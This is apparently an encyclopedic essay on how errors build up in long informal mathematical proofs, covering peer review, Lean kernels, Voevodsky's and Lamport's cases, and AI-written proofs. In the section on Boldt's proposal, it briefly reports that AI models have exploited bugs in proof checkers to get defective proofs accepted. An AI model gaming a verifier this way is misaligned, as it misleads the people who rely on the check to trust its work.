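# Error accumulation in long informal proofs and the case for mechanical checking

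## How mathematical proofs are checked

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms, definitions and established results. Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and for most of the subject's history the only way to check a proof was to read it. Reading works well for short proofs but is less dependable for long ones, because any step could contain an error, and one error may invalidate everything that depends on it. This worry is old, but it has become more pressing now that AI systems write proofs, some of them longer than any person will read. One response is to have a computer program check every inference. Some mathematicians reply that they already handle errors well enough, and others that enough careful readers, human or AI, will find the errors that matter.

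### Theorems, lemmas and steps

A definition fixes the meaning of a term. For example, a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. A theorem is a statement that has a proof. A lemma is a smaller theorem used mainly to prove a larger one, and a long proof may contain dozens of lemmas that depend on each other and on theorems from earlier papers. A proof step is a single inference from what is already established to something new.

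In principle, a proof can be broken into tiny steps. About a century ago, the German mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B" (restated in Nesterov 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). In practice, nobody submits papers in that form. Hales, in *Formal Proof*, cites a calculation that writing out the number 1 in full in the foundational system of the French group Bourbaki would take more than 4 trillion symbols.

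Authors also leave steps out for the reader's sake. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024) drew on 95 interviews with editors and publishers of mathematics journals and about a hundred referee reports. He points out that a proof with every detail included would be too long for other mathematicians to take in, and one of the referees complained of this. An informal proof, then, is written for readers in ordinary mathematical language, with the routine steps left out. Such a proof can still be careful, but a step that is routine for one reader may baffle another.

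### Flaws, gaps and false theorems

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has a proof of a few lines. Given any finite list of primes, let n be one more than their product. Dividing n by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so none of them divides n. But n has a prime divisor, which is therefore missing from the list. So no finite list contains all the primes.

Students often misremember the end of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. They conclude that n, the product of the listed primes plus one, is itself a new prime because none of the listed primes divides it. That doesn't follow, since n could be a product of several primes that are all missing from the list. The mistake is easy to miss because 2 × 3 + 1, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 and the next two numbers of this kind (211 and 2,311) are prime, but the one after that is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. This flaw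 can be repaired by changing "n is a new prime" to "n has a new prime divisor".

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes does not adapt directly to primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. The direct adaptation takes a finite list of such primes, multiplies them together, multiplies by 4 and adds 1. The result leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and no prime on the list divides it. The faulty step is to conclude that it must have a new prime divisor of the same kind. If the list contains only 5, the result is 21, or 3 × 7, and both 3 and 7 leave remainder 3. Rewording can't fix this, because two numbers that leave remainder 3 always multiply to one that leaves remainder 1. The flaw is fatal, which means that nobody can repair it without giving up the theorem or the method. Here the theorem can be kept by using 4P² + 1 instead, where P is the product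 of the listed primes, though it takes a separate lemma to show that all prime divisors of this number leave remainder 1.

A false theorem is an untrue statement that people took to be proved. Any supposed proof of it must contain a flaw, but a flawed proof can still reach a true conclusion. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had a paper accepted by *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal. While reading the galley proofs, he found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. He withdrew the paper, and two years later somebody else proved the result.

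A gap is a place where the text does not contain enough to take the reader from one statement to the next. The correct proof of Euclid's theorem above has one. Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, but 1 has none, so the proof needs to show that n is not 1. The Zuse Institute Berlin fills this gap in a commentary that sets the proof beside a computer-checked version (ZIB (2024)): no prime is 0, so their product is not 0, so n is not 1. Hales points to a deeper gap in the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*. To construct an equilateral triangle, Euclid draws two circles, each through the other's centre, and assumes that they cross, which his axioms do not guarantee. Until someone fills a gap, nobody knows whether the missing step is routine or the proof is flawed.

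### How people check an informal proof

The author is the first to check a proof. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave the author the main responsibility for checking, as does the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021). One editor held the author 100% responsible and the referee another 85%. Interviewees also thought that authors find the errors in their own papers more often than anyone else does.

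Colleagues check the proof next, through seminars, lecture courses and preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them), but a sympathetic audience can miss many errors. Nick Katz sat through a lecture course by Andrew Wiles on Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and noticed nothing wrong. Later, as a referee, Katz emailed Wiles questions about the manuscript and found a step that Wiles could not justify, which turned out to be a serious flaw.

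At the most prestigious journals, editors first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result is important. They look for a referee to check the proofs, often someone younger, only if those opinions are favourable. They usually ask for one report, because checking is so much work that doing it twice seems wasteful. The International Mathematical Union recommends at least three, because referees sometimes make mistakes. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, but for one of them 50 hours was not unusual, and another once spent about six weeks on nothing else.

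Guidelines of the American Mathematical Society require a referee to be "reasonably convinced of the accuracy of the paper", which is a much weaker standard than certifying each line. Editors would like every line checked, but in a small survey of 13 editors that Greiffenhagen summarizes, only half expected referees to check all the details. Referees describe getting an overview of the argument and then going to the hard part. One interviewee, having worked on the problem, opened a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing that the difficulty had to be there. Referees slow down when a result looks too strong for its methods or when the writing suddenly becomes vague. They pass quickly over whatever looks plausible, and they give more benefit of the doubt to authors with a good record, at least within the author's own specialty. One interviewee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found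 it excellent, and "simply believed the second part".

This is probably a sensible way to spend ten hours, but the errors that survive will tend to be in passages that looked fine to both the author and the referee. The interviews cannot show how many such errors there are, because they record what editors, mostly at higher-ranking journals, remember and believe, and nobody rechecked the papers.

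Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. Far more often they report a gap, a step they cannot follow, and the author supplies the missing detail. Sometimes the repair forces changes elsewhere in the paper, and sometimes the author withdraws it. Occasionally it remains unclear whether the proof is correct. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that this was because the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake.

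Checking continues after publication. Mathematicians sometimes cite published theorems without checking the proofs, which Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) describe as knowledge by testimony. But building on a theorem also tests it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees was listening to a doctoral student explain a new result at the blackboard and saw that it could not be true. The student's own computations were correct, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. Errors in papers that nobody uses can remain uncorrected indefinitely.

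Authors and referees can now also ask an AI model to look for errors in a manuscript, but the rules for this are still unsettled. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, asks reviewers who use AI to follow the publisher's policy, disclose how they used it and take responsibility for their recommendations. *Convergence*, a journal of the Mathematical Association of America, requires referees to confirm that they have not uploaded the manuscript to an AI tool. The mathematicians and other scholars who drafted the Leiden declaration were at least as worried about authors' use of AI, because it can produce faulty arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which adds to referees' workload.

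### How a program checks a formal proof

A formal proof is written in an artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so a purely mechanical process can verify it (Harrison, 2008). People write and check such proofs with software called proof assistants, and turning an informal statement or proof into a formal one is called formalization. Proof assistants include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar. The most widely used in mathematics is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013.

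Here is a complete theorem in Lean, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line contains the statement that for any two propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. The rest is the proof script. Its commands, which Lean users call tactics, are instructions for building a proof. The first tactic assumes "p and q" and names that assumption h. The second splits the goal "q and p" into two smaller goals, and the last two lines prove these using the right and left halves of h.

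Lean builds a single expression, the proof term, from the script. Here the term amounts to `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`. Lean then passes it to the kernel, the small program inside the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each inference. Every expression in Lean has a type, roughly as 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, and a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the type of the term from the types of its parts. Since h is a pair that proves p and q, `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. The new pair therefore proves "q and p", and the whole function proves "if p and q, then q and p". The kernel compares this type with the statement in the first line and accepts the theorem because they match. If the term returned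 the two halves in their original order, its type would be "if p and q, then p and q", and the kernel would reject it because that type does not match the statement.

Because the kernel examines only the finished term, it does not matter how anyone found the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust tactics, however complicated they are. A user could replace the four lines of script above with the single tactic `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically. An AI model that writes the script needs no more trust than `grind` does.

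Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains over a million lines of definitions and theorems that contributors have written and others have reviewed. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can cite it by name, so nobody starts from the axioms each time. Mathlib's proof of Euclid's theorem, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* reproduces, takes about ten lines. It shows that for every n there is a prime at least as large as n, using n! + 1 (the product of all the numbers from 1 to n, plus 1) in place of Euclid's product of primes. One lemma it cites is that if a number is not 1, its smallest factor above 1 is prime, so the script must include a proof that n! + 1 is not 1. The informal proof leaves this step to the reader, but Lean rejects the proof without it.

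Checking a formal proof is fast. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, one of Lean's kernels can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The work lies in formalizing the proof, and Hales in 2008 called transcribing even a single proof a major undertaking. Formal proofs can also be hard to read. *Formal vs informal proof*, a set of lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin, prints a fully formal proof that there are infinitely many primes, in the language of another checker, Metamath, and warns that readers may struggle even to identify what it proves. Acceptance by the kernel shows only that the formal statement has a proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, stresses that what the statement means is a separate question, which people still have to answer by reading it.

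### How long proofs get

One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees called 34 pages "already very long for a mathematics paper". Frederick Almgren's proof about the smoothness of higher-dimensional soap films was 1,728 pages long in preprint, and Hales wrote that he would count himself fortunate to work through it in a year. The classification of finite simple groups is even longer, spread across hundreds of articles. The AI proofs of 2026 are much larger. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, according to Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In November, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean.

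## The case that long proofs need mechanical checking

The case for mechanical checking draws on work by philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Every step of an informal proof carries some risk. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, warns that "every gap could hide an error that makes the entire result wrong".
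2. New kinds of argument carry more risk than familiar ones. "The more original the insight," the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky says in Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*, the more checking it needs afterwards.
3. Human attention is limited. No researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* points out.
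4. AI output grows faster than human attention. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) predicts that AI systems will soon write proofs "in volumes far beyond the capacity of humans to review them".
5. A program does not become less reliable per step as a proof gets longer. According to *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), any proof breaks down into minute steps, "each of which is routine enough for a computer to check".

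If all this is right, only mechanical checking can keep up with long and unfamiliar proofs, especially those that AI systems write.

### Why no step is certain

The worry about individual steps is at least as old as David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the section *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume grants that the rules of mathematics are infallible but points out that people make mistakes in applying them. A mathematician therefore regards a proof he has just found as only probable. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows more when his friends approve of it, and is highest when the learned world accepts it.

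Hume's example of long reasoning is a merchant's accounts. A long sum is a series of additions of two numbers. If each addition were certain, the total would be too. But nobody is completely certain of a long total, so even the simplest addition must carry some doubt. Merchants, he notes, structure their accounts so that the result is more dependable than the accountant.

Hume then argues that we must also doubt our estimate of our own reliability, then doubt that doubt, and so on until no belief is left. He doesn't repeat this further argument in his later work, and Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, suggests that he had realised it fails. The case for mechanical checking depends only on the claim that a small doubt about each step can become a serious doubt about a long proof.

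Philip Davis (1972), in *Fidelity in Mathematical Discourse*, also held that checking a proof can only show that it is probably correct. He thought mathematicians might one day work with derivations so long that this uncertainty would be an integral part of the subject. But he applied the point to machines as well as people, and thought their chances of error were of roughly the same order of magnitude on a cosmic scale. If he was right about that, machines are a less obvious remedy than the fifth premise suggests.

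### Lamport's structured proofs

Lamport's evidence came from rewriting proofs. Around the early 1970s he wanted to teach the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which states that if each of two sets can be paired off with part of the other, the two sets have the same size. He started from a half-page proof in a well-known topology textbook by John Kelley. He had written five pages of explanation before he realised that Kelley's proof was wrong. Some twenty years later, he reread the proof repeatedly and could find nothing wrong with it. Then he rewrote it in a more detailed format and found the error within minutes.

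*How to Write a Proof* (Lamport 1993) describes a format called a structured proof. The writer numbers every statement and justifies it directly underneath, naming the earlier statements used. A complicated justification becomes another numbered list, one level down. Lamport's rule is to keep adding levels until the lowest statements are obvious, and then add one more. Readers who want only the outline can stop at the top level.

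When Lamport and his colleague Martín Abadi rewrote their own conventional proofs in this way, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were correct. In their next project, they would often sketch a convincing proof on a blackboard, then discover that the conjecture was false when they tried to write out the structured version.

Lamport also wrote in 1993 that as many as a third of published mathematics papers contain mistakes. The figure has circulated for years, but its basis is narrow. Lamport (2019) explains in *Errors in Proofs* that it came from 51 reviews by one careful reader, the algebraist George Bergman, 17 of which reported an error. In the full set of 84 reviews, 28 reported an error and 11 an incorrect result. All the papers were in Bergman's own area of algebra, and Lamport had to judge which mistakes were more than misprints. A count of papers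 also doesn't show whether the longer ones had more errors. But the reviews do include a clear case of errors spreading. Two of the papers had false theorems because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong.

Structured proofs depend on the author's honesty about what is obvious. One mathematician told Lamport that he had written a structured proof of Kelley's theorem and still couldn't find the error. He found it only when he typed the proof up for Lamport to read. Lamport (2022), in *Making Math More Rigorous*, concludes that only machine checking will prevent errors by authors who don't care whether their proofs are correct. He still recommends structured proofs to most mathematicians, because he expects machine-checked ones to remain impractical outside a few areas for another couple of decades.

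### Voevodsky's errors

Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, turned to mechanical proof checking. In his 2014 talk *Univalent Foundations*, published that year as *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, he describes two errors in his own work.

The first mistake was in a paper Vladimir Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the basis for motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. He and his collaborators used the paper to avoid relying on a lemma by Spencer Bloch, whose published proof had also turned out to be wrong. The eventual repair of Bloch's proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. Several groups of mathematicians studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed the mistake. Voevodsky discovered it only when he lectured on the material in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every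 step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated. Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications, and published the correction in 2006.

The other, worse error was in a theorem about higher-dimensional structures called ∞-groupoids, which Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1989. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint arguing that the theorem could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson could not show where their proof went wrong, so other mathematicians could not tell whether the mistake was in the proof or in his counterexample. They stopped using the theorem, but nobody confronted Voevodsky and Kapranov, who both had strong reputations. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013.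 He told Nautilus that he and Kapranov had proved the difficult cases but had never bothered to check the simple case, where the theorem is false.

According to Voevodsky, readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others they know to be correct. Around 2000 he was working on a new subject he called 2-theories. Writing it out rigorously enough would have taken enormous effort and produced a text that was very hard to read, and he could not see who would catch his mistakes. He largely gave up curiosity-driven research and decided that the only real long-term solution was for computers to verify mathematical reasoning. He could find no practical proof assistant at the time, and he went on to develop univalent foundations, an alternative to set theory as a basis for mathematics that suits proof assistants better. By 2014 he was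 doing his mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer worried constantly about errors.

Nautilus counts two errors in about 60 papers, which is not many, but Voevodsky was scared by how long they lasted, six or seven years in one case and 24 in the other. He told Quanta Magazine (2015) that mathematics was becoming so large and complex that there was "a danger of an accumulation of mistakes".

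His history gives weaker support to the idea that novelty makes errors more likely. He estimated that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% checking, and that more original work needs a larger share of checking. But by his own account, one of his errors survived partly because the argument looked familiar, and the other was in the easy case of a theorem. New kinds of argument may contain more flaws, but readers may also read them more carefully.

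### More papers than readers

When Voevodsky gave his talk, people wrote all the proofs he was worried about. That had changed by October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours. At that rate, specialists would need about 5,800 to 7,200 hours to write one referee's report on each paper.

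Some opponents of mechanical checking are just as worried about attention. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who with Alan Perlis published a well-known attack on formal program verification in 1979, responded to the OpenAI release with *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They warn that the "finite supply of human attention" won't keep up with the work of separating good results from bad. They don't think a proof checker solves this, because in their view a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it.

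The number theorist Alex Kontorovich (2025) argues in *The Shape of Math To Come* that the problem would remain even if AI systems made fewer mistakes. He calculates that a system that is right 99% of the time at each step has almost no chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error, but he accepts that future systems may be reliable over much longer chains. He then imagines a system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are completely correct and one contains a subtle error, such as a misplaced minus sign. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 papers to find the wrong one, would spend most of his time confirming correct work, and might still miss the error. He would much rather have an AI that produced ten papers a year, each with a formal proof, provided he could read the formal statements well enough to see that they meant what he intended.

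Kontorovich concedes that 99% accuracy may be better than that of the published literature. But he argues that readers of human work can judge which papers to trust by the quality of the writing, whether the author uses techniques in standard ways, and whether the paper handles awkward cases. A hundred papers from one AI system would give readers no such basis for trusting some more than others. He also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who is less motivated to read an AI-written paper properly because its author did not believe it to be true, only plausible.

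This argument is convincing for a system with 99% accuracy, which would produce a flawed paper every day. Kontorovich says that 99.999% would not be good enough either, because any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable. But at 99.999%, the same system would produce one flawed paper about every thousand days. Mathematicians already build on a literature with far more errors than that, so it is hard to believe they would refuse to use it. They would, however, need a way to know that the error rate was that low.

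### What changes when a program does the checking

A kernel applies the same rules to every inference, so its checking doesn't become less thorough as a proof gets longer. This makes it useful when the proof's author is unreliable. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a language model can propose one candidate proof after another, and the checker will reject every incorrect one as long as it works correctly.

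Mechanical checking also reduces how much people have to read to just the definitions and the theorem's statement. In a collection of machine-checked proofs, Kallel (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people had to inspect, a ratio of 379 to 1. Not all of those statements were easy to read, since they introduced 218 new definitions instead of using ones the community had already examined. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) likewise concludes that formalization can greatly reduce the need for careful human review but not eliminate it.

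Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he describes this as basically an appeal to authority. He does not consider himself to know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Davis's point applies here too, because people write kernels and kernels can have bugs. But trusting a kernel is different from trusting a referee, because someone who finds a bug in a kernel can fix it and recheck every earlier proof. Nobody can do the same for everything a careless referee has approved.

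Until recently, the best objection to mechanical checking was the amount of work it took. In September 2025 Kontorovich could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, because its library lacked the necessary definitions. He thought ordinary mathematics was growing faster than the formal libraries, which would never catch up unless AI took over much of the work. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* reports that AI agents have since formalized the classification of finite simple groups, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project, a huge reference work on algebraic geometry. The couple of decades Lamport predicted turned out to be less than five years, at least for authors with access to strong AI models.

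### A proposed duty to formalize

If AI can write formal proofs, perhaps authors who use it should have to supply them. Axel Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, proposed this in August in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026). He argues that proofs by language models are often wrong in very subtle ways, and that anyone who reports such a result has a responsibility to provide a formalization. The Leiden declaration asks for a formalization only where it is feasible and appropriate. Boldt also wants authors to publish their prompts and write an explanation for human readers.

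He accepts that formalizing a proof does not guarantee it is correct. The formal definitions may not match the informal ones, and AI models have exploited bugs in proof checkers to get defective proofs accepted. He still thinks a formal proof is much more likely to be correct, and easier to check, than a long and novel informal one. He would not require authors to meet Mathlib's standards, which takes specialized knowledge.

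Recent practice suggests that the duty would be demanding but not absurd. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A Lean version followed about a month later. In July OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about graphs, and released a formalization with it. Yet most of the company's October papers came without any Lean code and would have failed Boldt's test.

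Authors might object that other mathematicians face no such rule. Boldt replies that people who use AI do much less work and should therefore face a higher burden of proof, partly to protect referees from too many poor papers. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it doesn't explain why only AI-assisted proofs should need formalizing. Voevodsky's errors were in papers written by people, and a long human proof can contain just as many unchecked steps.

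### Which premises can be tested

The rate of flawed steps in proofs may be changing. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, presents the results of searching for counterexamples to the claims in 656 preprints from before August 2026 and 137 from August and September. The share with an error so serious that a central claim needed reworking fell from 5.95% to 1.46%, and the share in which no counterexample was found rose from about 36% to 61%. Part of the reason may be that mathematicians now check drafts with an AI model before posting them, as many of Gehrunger's colleagues told him they do. The later figure for serious errors represents only two papers, and a search for counterexamples will not find a flawed proof of a true statement. Still, if the trend is real, AI may be making at least some of the literature more reliable.

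Researchers could test the claim about novelty by comparing flaw rates in new and familiar kinds of argument of similar length. They can also measure how quickly AI output grows and how many hours people spend checking it. The claim about programs follows from their design, since a correct kernel is equally reliable at every step, but whether a particular kernel is correct is an empirical question.

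Even if all five premises are true, they do not quite establish that only mechanical checking can keep up. Human attention may be scarce, but AI systems can also read proofs, and the supply of AI readers can grow with the supply of AI authors. A flawed step also does not always invalidate the results that depend on it, as Voevodsky found when a weaker lemma was enough. The argument therefore also requires that AI readers miss too many flaws and that enough of those flaws do lasting damage.

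## The case that informal mathematics survives its errors

Mathematicians have published faulty proofs and false theorems for centuries, and mathematics has not collapsed. Some critics of mechanical checking think this is because an important theorem does not depend on a single written proof. People read the proof, find other proofs, use the theorem and connect it with other results, which tends to expose serious errors. If that is right, mathematicians can deal with most flaws as they find them, and removing every flaw in advance isn't worth the effort.

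### How theorems earn belief

The best-known version of this argument began as an attack on program verification, which tries to prove formally that software meets its specification. Supporters of verification wanted programming to become more like mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that mathematicians hardly ever use formal proofs and instead become confident in a theorem through a social process.

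"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a proof as a message. A mathematician who thinks he has a proof first tries it out on colleagues, and reconsiders if they are unimpressed. If his colleagues believe it, he writes it up for referees and then for a wider audience. Readers who accept the proof put it in their own terms, which often produces new proofs. Other people generalize the theorem or use it to prove something else, and their confidence grows if no contradiction turns up.

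One example that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis give is forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in the 1960s to prove a theorem in set theory. It was so radical that hardly anyone understood the proof. Other logicians then recast the idea in algebraic terms, generalized it and found new uses for it. In a 1977 conference version of their paper, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis reported that half of the papers they randomly selected from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* made essential use of forcing.

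Another example fits the three authors' case less well. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's, despite trying hard. A third group then found another proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. The three authors concluded that a proof alone does little to make a theorem believable. But the example also shows that experts can fail to find an error by reading, even when they know that one of two proofs is wrong. If only one group had worked on the problem, the error might have gone unnoticed.

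According to De Millo and colleagues, formal verifications cannot earn belief in this way. They are long and tedious but shallow, so nobody will explain one to a colleague or borrow an idea from it, and people must believe it blindly or not at all. The three authors also feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who are sure a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so any failure is massive. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected none.

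A formal proof is also fragile in a stricter sense, since one wrong step invalidates the whole derivation. An informal proof with a small slip can still give readers good reason to believe the theorem. But a proof checker's kernel would reject the faulty derivation, so this fragility is a problem mainly for formal proofs that nobody has checked by machine.

### Replies to the 1979 paper

Lamport replied in a letter to the editor that November. He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. In his view, it offered a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted.

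The argument also applies less well to theorems than to programs. A 2021 post on the blog Computational Complexity notes that it is hard even to state what a complicated program should do, whereas for most mathematical statements it is clear what one wants to prove. According to the same post, the 1979 paper had a large effect on program verification, leading funders to cut support and advisers to steer students away.

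"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) wrongly predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone managed to build one, would never report that a real program was verified. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, with the proof assistant Isabelle. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, reassessed the paper's arguments in 2025 in light of decades of such progress. Projects like seL4 suggest that a proof needs interested readers only if people check it by reading it.

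That does not refute the whole 1979 paper. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" points out that what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to pass from one to the other informally. The same is true of a theorem and its statement in Lean. Kallel makes a similar argument about mathematics, but takes it from a 1988 paper by the philosopher James Fetzer. A program can compare two formal statements, but a person must still judge whether either one captures the question mathematicians originally asked. According to Kallel, the part of the 1979 paper that survives is its central claim that mathematics is trustworthy because of its readers and not because of mechanical checking.

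### Avigad's account of reliability

The 1979 paper describes how belief in a theorem grows but says less about why that belief should usually be correct. Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to explain this. He accepts that an informal proof is correct only if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. He is puzzled by how fallible readers can judge this from a sketch when the formal version might have thousands of steps and one wrong step would invalidate it.

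His answer is that mathematicians, like engineers, build things that tolerate small defects. One way to do this is to reduce how much the reader has to check. A lemma lets readers use a result without keeping its proof in mind, and an analogy lets them concentrate on what is new. For example, every whole number above 1 factors into primes in essentially one way, and something similar holds for the Gaussian integers (numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1). Someone who knows the proof for whole numbers can follow the one for Gaussian integers by looking mainly at where the two might behave differently, such as in division with remainder.

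Mathematicians also try to make errors easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jonathan Borwein showed a computer's negative answer to a complicated sum that had no negative terms. Borwein counted this in the software's favour, because such an obvious mistake would fool nobody. Stating a lemma as generally as possible also helps expose errors, since it gives readers more chances to find a counterexample.

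Suppose a proof about groups, which are systems of operations such as rearrangements, assumes that (ab)² equals a²b², as it does in ordinary arithmetic. An experienced reader will test this on the rearrangements of three objects in a row. Let a swap the first two objects and b swap the last two. Doing either swap twice changes nothing, so a²b² changes nothing. Doing a and then b turns ABC into BCA, and doing that again gives CAB. So (ab)² does change the order, and the reader has found a flaw without following the rest of the proof.

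Redundancy also protects theorems from errors in their proofs. Mathematicians have published more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, so a mistake in one of them would not threaten the theorem. Within a proof, mathematicians can often replace a faulty argument for a lemma without changing the rest.

Avigad's account of how informal mathematics could be reliable is plausible, but he supports it with illustrations rather than measurements, so it does not show how reliable mathematics is. Redundancy and analogy also protect some results better than others. A central theorem from a century ago has many proofs and a large stock of examples to test it on, while the result of a new 300-page proof has only that proof, and there may be no familiar proof to compare it with. Long, novel proofs therefore get the least help from redundancy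 and analogy, and these are the proofs that worry supporters of mechanical checking.

### Tolerating faults

If structure limits the harm that errors do, perhaps eliminating them is the wrong goal. In 2014, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Timothy Chow suggested that mathematicians could greatly reduce errors in the literature, even without computers, if they cared enough. He thought they tolerated some risk and preferred some errors to a huge amount of extra work.

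Arthan (2014), in *Formally verifying "checkers is a draw"*, replied that mathematicians have fault tolerance, which is different from risk tolerance. To tolerate risk, an engineer estimates how likely each component is to fail, works out the risk for the whole system and decides whether it is acceptable. Arthan did not think mathematicians should need to do this. Good mathematicians check the proofs they rely on and expect to find mistakes. When they find one, they fix it, look for another reference or write their own proof.

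The harm errors do depends on how common they are, whether people find them before relying on the flawed results, and whether repairs are usually possible. A high flaw rate may therefore do less harm than a low one if its flaws are caught early and can usually be repaired.

Arthan's description of good mathematicians is probably too generous to apply to mathematicians in general. Many cite published theorems without checking the proofs, and several groups built on Voevodsky's faulty paper for years without noticing the mistake.

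The idea that repairs usually work has better support. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in homological algebra, which supplies tools to much of modern geometry and topology. Amnon Neeman found a counterexample four decades later. Roos then showed that the theorem holds under a mild extra assumption. The cases people usually work with satisfy it, so little of what they had built on the theorem was in danger. AI proofs may be repairable too. Four days after OpenAI released its 722 papers, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three proofs that the company had withdrawn and 14 that had needed repairs. They considered this normal for research mathematics, but four days is only long enough to find the easiest errors.

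The Roos case is also less surprising than it first appears. A false theorem can survive for 40 years with much depending on it only if people keep to the cases where it works. If many people used it in other cases, they would probably run into a contradiction, and somebody would trace it back to the theorem. Old errors therefore tend to be harmless, and they are a poor guide to how much damage a new error would do.

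### Flawed proofs of true theorems

A flawed proof is easiest to repair when the theorem is true. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the essayist Gwern collects examples of mathematical mistakes and concludes that "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right". He finds this surprising, because in fields such as psychology bad methods usually lead to wrong results.

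According to Richard Hamming, Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, thought that most of the new results in the papers under review were true but that perhaps half the proofs were plain wrong. Gian-Carlo Rota told a story that David Hilbert's collected papers contained so many errors that the publishers hired a young mathematician, Olga Taussky-Todd, to correct them. In Rota's story, she fixed every mistake in three years without major changes to the theorems, except in a late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

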